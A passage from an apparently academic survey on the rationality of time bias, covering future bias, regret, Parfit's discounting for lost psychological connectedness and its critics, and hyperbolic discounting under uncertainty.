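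### Does bias toward the future distort our plans?

In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan argue that the bias toward the future leads people who also want to avoid regret to plan badly. They define regret as preferring that one had chosen differently. They assume that a well-informed person may rationally avoid an option she knows she will regret if she has another that she knows she will never regret.

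Suppose Jack wins a free dinner at a French restaurant, which he can have on any night from Monday to Sunday. Every night is equally convenient, and the food will be equally good. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish he had booked a later night, so that the dinner was still ahead of him. The same is true of every night except Sunday, so he books Sunday. Greene and Sullivan think this is a bad reason to put off a pleasure.

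Billy can have two cookies now or one cookie later. If he eats the two, he will immediately wish he had chosen the one, because it would still be in the future. He settles for one cookie to avoid this regret. Greene and Sullivan blame the bias for both plans, since they see nothing wrong with wanting to avoid regret.

The example of Billy depends on how little he cares about the past. Suppose he counts a past pleasure at a fifth of its value. Once he has eaten two cookies, they are worth 0.4 to him, and he wishes he had one to look forward to instead, worth 1. But if he chooses the single cookie, then after eating it he has a past pleasure worth 0.2 and regrets missing one worth 0.4. Only someone who gives past pleasures no weight can be sure of never regretting the single cookie, and most of the people who read about favourite meals gave past pleasures some weight.

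Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, objects that Jack's regret would not last. If he dines on Monday, he may wish all week that he had waited, but by the following Monday every possible date is in the past and he has nothing left to regret. Bnefsi thinks it is not rational to avoid an option merely because it brings temporary regret. That seems too strict, since people sensibly avoid a bad week. But if Jack may avoid a bad week, it is hard to see what is wrong with booking Sunday, since he loses nothing by it. Bnefsi also points out that Billy's single cookie has no deadline. Whenever Billy eats it, he could have waited longer, so he will regret either choice and should take the two cookies. Greene and Sullivan could avoid this problem by fixing the date of the single cookie, but they would still have to assume that Billy cares nothing for past pleasures.

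In 2011 Tom Dougherty described a more harmful trap, which *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* sets out and disputes. A patient knows she is on one of two courses of surgery. The early course is four hours on Monday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday.

- Before Monday, a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 if she is on the late one. On average this adds a minute, but it cuts the worst outcome from five hours to four hours and 31 minutes. Being cautious, she takes it.
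- On Wednesday, with temporary amnesia, she can take another pill. This one adds 30 minutes on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. She now cares only about the pain still to come, so the late course looks worse to her, and she takes this pill too.

Whichever course she is on, she ends up with one more minute of pain and gets nothing for it.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* replies that the fault may lie only in the combination. One can rationally prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, or pears to apples, but not all three at once. In a study of 75 philosophy students, 19 said they would take both pills, and taking one pill did not make a student more likely to take the other. That shows how many people might fall into the trap, but not which attitude is to blame. Dougherty does have some reason to blame the bias, because the patient is equally cautious on both days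 but changes her mind about which course is worse. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, concludes more narrowly that the bias is permissible as long as one never acts on it. The patient could then be glad that Monday's pain was over and still refuse the Wednesday pill.

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, later gave examples that don't depend on caution or a wish to avoid regret. In one, Victoria counts past pains and pleasures at a fifth of their value. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend an hour the next day sunbathing or mowing the lawn. Sunbathing is worth 10 to her. Mowing is worth 5, because the discomfort counts for −10 and the tidy lawn for 15. She therefore chooses to sunbathe. When the hour is over, the pleasure she has had is worth only 2 to her, while having mowed would be worth 15 − 2 = 13, and she wishes she had mowed. Dougherty thinks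 this change of mind is irrational, though he knows "from bitter experience" that some readers won't agree.

### Justified, beyond assessment, or no different?

Podgorski (2025) observes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that common sense accepts some ways of caring about time and rejects others, but that these judgments are surprisingly hard to justify. Three recent proposals address this difficulty in different ways.

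Karhu's *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* (2022) defends the bias without relying on the passage of time. Suppose that tomorrow you will travel back to 1350 and suffer ten hours of agony when you arrive. That pain is centuries in the past, but you would dread it like any other. Karhu infers that we care about what comes later in our own lives, whatever the date. He suggests that the relation that gives us reason for self-concern is stronger toward our later selves than toward our earlier ones.

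His main argument for this uses an imaginary man, Wholly. Surgeons transplant the two halves of Wholly's brain into different bodies, and the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both remember his life. Before the operation, Wholly has reason to dread pain that either of them will feel. If self-concern were as strong toward the past as toward the future, Lefty should care about Wholly as he cares about himself. He should then share Wholly's concern for Righty and dread Righty's pain about as much as his own, which seems absurd.

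Karhu's view also makes sense of the distress of the exile, who has no such relation to any part of his mother's life, past or future. It would therefore let someone accept both the patient's relief and the exile's distress without giving up the case against Proximus. But in its simplest form it gives us no self-interested reason to care about our past at all. Karhu allows that the relation might instead hold toward the past, but more weakly. He admits that this may look nearly circular unless someone can say what makes it weaker.

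Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that the bias toward the future is neither rational nor irrational. She says we can assess a preference only if we can properly imagine both options. To judge how bad yesterday's operation was, the patient must imagine it from the inside, as happening now. But to have a preference that depends on its being past, he must also imagine it as past, and he can't coherently do both. If Phillips is right, we can condemn the bias toward the near without explaining why relief is different. But her standard seems too demanding. The patient can imagine what the operation was like while believing that it happened yesterday, and that seems enough for him to know what he is hoping for.

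Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, suspect that the two biases are either both rational or both irrational. They put a similar story about astronauts to 460 people and kept 215 who passed their checks. About three-quarters showed a bias toward the future, wanting a favourite meal tomorrow rather than yesterday or a disliked one yesterday rather than tomorrow. Bias toward the near was less common. Of those asked about a favourite meal, 57 per cent wanted it tomorrow rather than in a year, but only a third of those asked about a disliked meal wanted to put it off for a year. People with one bias were moderately more likely to have the other (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match).

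Latham and colleagues infer that the two biases probably share a cause, and they argue that each likely cause would justify both biases or neither. But a correlation of this size is compatible with separate causes, and even a shared cause might justify only one of the biases. Their argument still raises a problem for anyone who excuses relief that pain is past because we can't control the past. We usually have less control over what happens in thirty years than over what happens tomorrow. If having no control over a pain is a reason not to care about it, having less control would seem to be a reason to care less.

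## Can personal identity or uncertainty justify caring less about the further future?

Distance in time usually involves more than a loss of control. Over forty years, a person's memories fade, her character changes, and a good thing promised at the end may never arrive. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that mere distance is no reason to care less might still care less about her old age for one of these reasons.

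### The Reductionist View

Parfit holds the Reductionist View, that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. He therefore rejects what most people assume, that whether some future person will be them is a deep fact, separate from any facts about that person's body and mind. He compares a person to a nation, which lasts only because various connections hold between one period of its history and the next.

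Parfit uses "psychological connectedness" to mean the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times, which hold to different degrees. A woman of 70 may remember little of being 20 and have none of the ambitions she had then. She is only weakly connected to her younger self, but the two are still psychologically continuous, because strong links join her at 20 to her at 21, her at 21 to her at 22, and so on up to 70.

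This view makes it harder to avoid the question Sidgwick put to Hume's followers, why one part of a series of feelings should care specially about another. Some philosophers think there is no good answer. They accept what Parfit calls the Extreme Claim, that if the Reductionist View is true, nobody has any special reason to care about his own future. John Perry, for example, thinks he has some reason to prevent anyone's pain, but usually no extra reason to prevent a pain because it will be his. The Moderate Claim is that psychological connectedness and continuity give us a reason for special concern, even without a further fact.

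Parfit could refute neither claim. He had once compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to a daytime moon, which may dominate the sky once the sun has set. But he came to think that someone who values only the further fact could reply, "Night is not day." If we object that we care about our children without being identical to them, an extremist can ask why we should care now about what will happen to them later, and can add that we don't anticipate a child's pain as we anticipate our own. Nor does the strength of our concern for our own futures show that it is justified, since evolution would have given us that concern whether or not we had reason for it.

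The Extreme Claim would do little to justify Proximus in caring less about his further future, because it implies that he has no special reason to care about his own pain, whether it comes this afternoon or next year.

### Discounting for lost connections

Parfit's own case for discounting starts from the Moderate Claim, on which connectedness is one of the two relations that give him reason to care about his own future. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further off. But connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods, so he concludes that he may rationally care less about the parts of his future to which he is less connected.

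In an earlier version, Parfit relied on a general principle: when an important relation holds to a lesser degree, it is not irrational to think it less important. Shelly Kagan objected that this begs the question, because an opponent can say that connectedness is an exception, at least for the losses that occur in ordinary lives. Similarly, if every marble taken from a jar so far has been white, one can't insist that the last marble is white because all the marbles are. Parfit accepted the objection and now argues directly that connectedness is no exception, pointing out that people reasonably attach less importance to weaker degrees of friendship, indebtedness and responsibility.

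Parfit says that nobody can defensibly deny this conclusion, which seems too strong. Someone might hold that even a modest degree of connectedness is enough for full concern, just as a mother may love her grown-up son as much as ever although she has less to do with him. Parfit has made lesser concern look reasonable, but he hasn't ruled out that equal concern is required.

A defender of equal concern can also point out that all the parts of my future are equally mine. Parfit replies that this is true but trivial. All my relatives are equally my relatives, including the birds outside the window, if we trace our ancestors back far enough. If I leave most of my money to my children, my cousins can't demand an equal share just because they are relatives too.

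Invented numbers can illustrate how much discounting the argument could allow. Suppose a man's connectedness to his future self justifies giving a pain a month away 0.99 of its full weight, and a pain forty years away 0.5. He must choose between six hours of pain tomorrow and ten hours later. If the ten hours would come in a month, they count as 9.9, and he should choose the six. If they would come in forty years, they count as 5, and he can defend choosing them. He could defend putting the six hours off for a month only if the delay added less than four minutes of pain.

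The argument doesn't justify ordinary impatience over days or weeks, such as that of Proximus and the dental patient. Parfit says that his connections to himself tomorrow may not be much closer than his connections to himself next year.

Connectedness doesn't always fall with time, either. Podgorski imagines someone about to undergo a hormonal disturbance that will alter his personality for a week. This person may be more closely connected to himself next month than to himself in three days. On Parfit's view, he could then care more about the later pain.

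Podgorski also discusses an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that the rate of this kind of discounting won't be constant, because different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose half of a woman's connections lose half their strength every ten years and the rest never fade. Her concern for her future self then falls to 0.75 of its full strength after ten years and 0.625 after twenty. At 30, she gives 80 units of enjoyment at age 40 a value of 60, and 100 units at age 50 a value of 62.5, so she plans to wait for the larger reward. At 40, if her connections to the future fade in the same way, she values the two at 80 and 75 and takes the smaller reward. Anyone who thinks preference reversals are irrational must object to this one too. A defender of Parfit could answer that her reasons have changed, because at 40 she stands in different relations to her later selves than she did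 at 30.

### Why Parfit calls imprudence immoral

Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may die early and painfully fifty years later. Parfit thinks this is irrational only if the boy's discount rate is too steep to be justified by the psychological connections he will lose. He admits that his theory does not yet explain what makes a rate too steep. But he thinks we should criticise great imprudence whether or not it is irrational, so he proposes to call it morally wrong.

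He suggests two grounds for this. The boy is increasing the total amount of suffering, which is bad even if he is the one who will suffer. He may also have special obligations to his future self, as people have to their children or patients. Parfit knows that many people think how we treat ourselves is not a moral matter, but he asks them to compare future selves with future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves against what we do now.

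If causing pain is wrong because it adds to the total amount of suffering, an hour of pain adds the same amount whatever year it comes in. Sidgwick's equal weighting of all times then becomes a rule of morality, though he presented it as a rule of prudence. Proximus would act wrongly if he chose ten hours of pain next year over one hour today, whether or not his choice was irrational.

### Is the person deciding the whole or a part?

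Brink thinks we can condemn the boy on prudential grounds, without appealing to morality. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* he objects that Parfit's discounting would give people less reason to improve themselves. If an addict will be very different once he recovers, he would have less reason to seek the benefits of recovery. But Brink also argues that a change of character doesn't reduce connectedness if the person helps to bring it about. On this account, the addict keeps his reason to recover because he stays closely connected to the man who benefits.

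Brink also points out that identity must consist in continuity, not connectedness. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. But A can be strongly connected to B, and B to C, while A has hardly any connections to C. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Parfit's argument, which is about what gives us reason to care, not what makes us the same person.

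Brink has a stronger objection to the analogy of the relatives. A man dividing his own estate may favour his children, but a whole life is more like property that belongs to the entire family, where equal shares seem right. Brink thinks the whole person makes the decision, and the present self represents that person as officials represent a nation. A follower of Parfit will deny that the present self has to be so impartial. Still, anyone who thinks she makes choices about her future on behalf of her whole life has a good reason to reject the discount.

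Cases that separate pain from a person's plans also count against Parfit. Jeff McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more good years, but with no memory of her past and a very different character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the cure is rational, and he explains this by discounting for lost connectedness. Podgorski would take the cure and thinks anyone reluctant to take it may simply be giving priority to her current projects and loved ones.

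He tests this with a man called Jekyll, who must have a painful operation and also take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connectedness could justify giving up decades of good life, it should easily justify choosing the extra hour of pain. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that Jekyll should have the shorter operation. Parfit claims only that Jekyll may discount the later pain, not that he must, but even this seems hard to accept here. People hardly ever stop minding pain, even when their ambitions change.

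### Bonds with nearer selves

In *Should We Delay Gratification?*, Dorsey defends some bias toward the near without relying on a theory of identity. He believes in temporal neutrality but doubts the usual arguments for it. We may do more for our friends and children than for strangers because of our bonds with them. Dorsey suggests that people can likewise have stronger bonds with their nearer selves, with whom they interact more and still share projects. If so, they may favour those selves, though someone without such bonds need not favour them.

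Dorsey uses the comparison against Brink's argument from compensation. I may help my child even if a stranger would gain more from my help. Similarly, a person can agree that she will get a larger benefit later but deny that it matters as much to her now. He concludes that Brink begs the question by assuming that any later benefit at least as large as the sacrifice is adequate compensation.

Podgorski doubts that the bonds between a person's selves are enough like bonds between people to justify favouring nearer selves. We often owe others special concern because of gratitude, shared experiences or implicit promises, and none of these distinguishes your self next month from your self in thirty years. Dorsey could reply that caring more about someone is itself a reason to favour them. But if caring only means giving someone's interests extra weight, then anyone who favoured people with green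 eyes would be justified just because he favoured them. If it means something closer to love, it is not obvious that people love their nearer selves more. Shared projects seem the best basis for Dorsey's view, but they do little to justify discounting pain, since a man who knows he will have given up his novel by 50 has no less reason to avoid toothache at that age than if he were still writing it.

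### Do people who feel less connected discount more?

In *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009) measured how continuous people felt with their future selves. Participants later made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum at once ($15 to $83) and a larger sum ($30 to $85) after 10 to 75 days. Among the 65 people who completed both stages, those who felt more continuous discounted the delayed money less. In the same series of studies, people who felt more continuous had also built up more financial assets, even after allowing for age and education. Bartels and Urminsky, in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), experimentally changed how connected people felt to their future selves and found that those who felt less connected chose more impatiently.

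Later results are mixed and mostly concern related questions. UCLA Anderson Review describes a follow-up to the 2009 paper that used a survey of nearly 6,400 Americans to study how people manage their household finances. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt in 2026 to replicate a 2015 finding by Bartels and Urminsky. In the replication, reminding people what else their money could buy made them less willing to spend, but this effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves.

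Even a perfectly reliable result would only explain why people discount. They might still be wrong about how much they will change, or wrong to care less because of it. The delays in the 2009 study were also short, and hardly anyone's character changes much in 75 days. A person who takes less money now because her self in two months feels like a stranger is probably misjudging how much she will change, and Parfit's argument would not justify her choice.

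### When the good may never arrive

Nobody disputes that a person may care less about a good because she is less likely to get it. Suppose a pleasure worth 100 is ten years away, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that something will prevent it. The chance that she gets it is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so it counts as about 82 now. Sidgwick allowed this kind of discount. Brink adds that it affects only what it is reasonable to do on one's evidence. If the later pleasure does come, it gives as strong a reason as an equal pleasure today.

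A known, constant risk produces a constant discount rate, and so no preference reversals. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that an unknown risk has a different effect, in a derivation that *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) sets out. Call the risk λ. If λ is constant, a good survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose a woman doesn't know λ, but thinks small risks likelier than large ones, so that her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. To find the chance that the good survives, she averages over all the possible risks:

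S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ, for λ from 0 to ∞

= (1/k) / (1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt)

Economists call this curve hyperbolic. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, because if the risk is high, the good will probably be lost early. If the good has lasted a long time, the risk is probably low, so waiting another month is less dangerous.

With k = 1 a month, this rule led someone to plan for 100 units at month 3 and then take 60 at month 2 instead. Suppose a single firm has promised her both rewards, and the only risk is that it goes bankrupt first. At month 0 she values the 60 at 20 and the 100 at 25, as before. At month 2 the firm is still in business, and she should take that into account. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives an updating rule that lowers her average estimate of the risk from 1 a month to 1/3. The chance that the firm lasts another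 month is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, so she values the 100 at 75 and waits for it.

| Seen from | If she learns from the firm's survival: value of the 60 / the 100 | If she doesn't: value of the 60 / the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 20 / 25 | 20 / 25 |
| Month 1 | 40 / 50 | 30 / 33.3 |
| Month 2 | 60 / 75 | 60 / 50 |

If she takes the 60, she is treating the firm as no safer than it seemed two months ago. Uncertainty can explain the shape of her discounting without justifying her change of mind.

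Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), also conclude that Sozou's model can't account for preference reversals. They say it even predicts the opposite, that people grow more patient as the date approaches. In this example, though, the 100 is always worth a quarter more than the 60, because her valuation at month 0 already allowed for what she would learn if the firm survived.

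Dasgupta and Maskin describe a different kind of uncertainty that can make switching sensible. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries will make a bigger meal but will probably ripen later. At first the bird does best to watch the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass without ripe fruit, the chance of an early meal shrinks at both bushes, but the bird loses more at the blackberry bush because that meal would have been bigger. Eventually it does better to move to the raspberries. The bird switches because it has new information, so this isn't the kind of preference reversal that troubles economists.

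They suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to situations like this, and these urges can mislead us when the timing is unusual. If a person knows that the 60 will come in month 2 and the 100 in month 3, with no chance of either coming early, she may still feel the urge to switch, but she doesn't have the blackbird's reason to.
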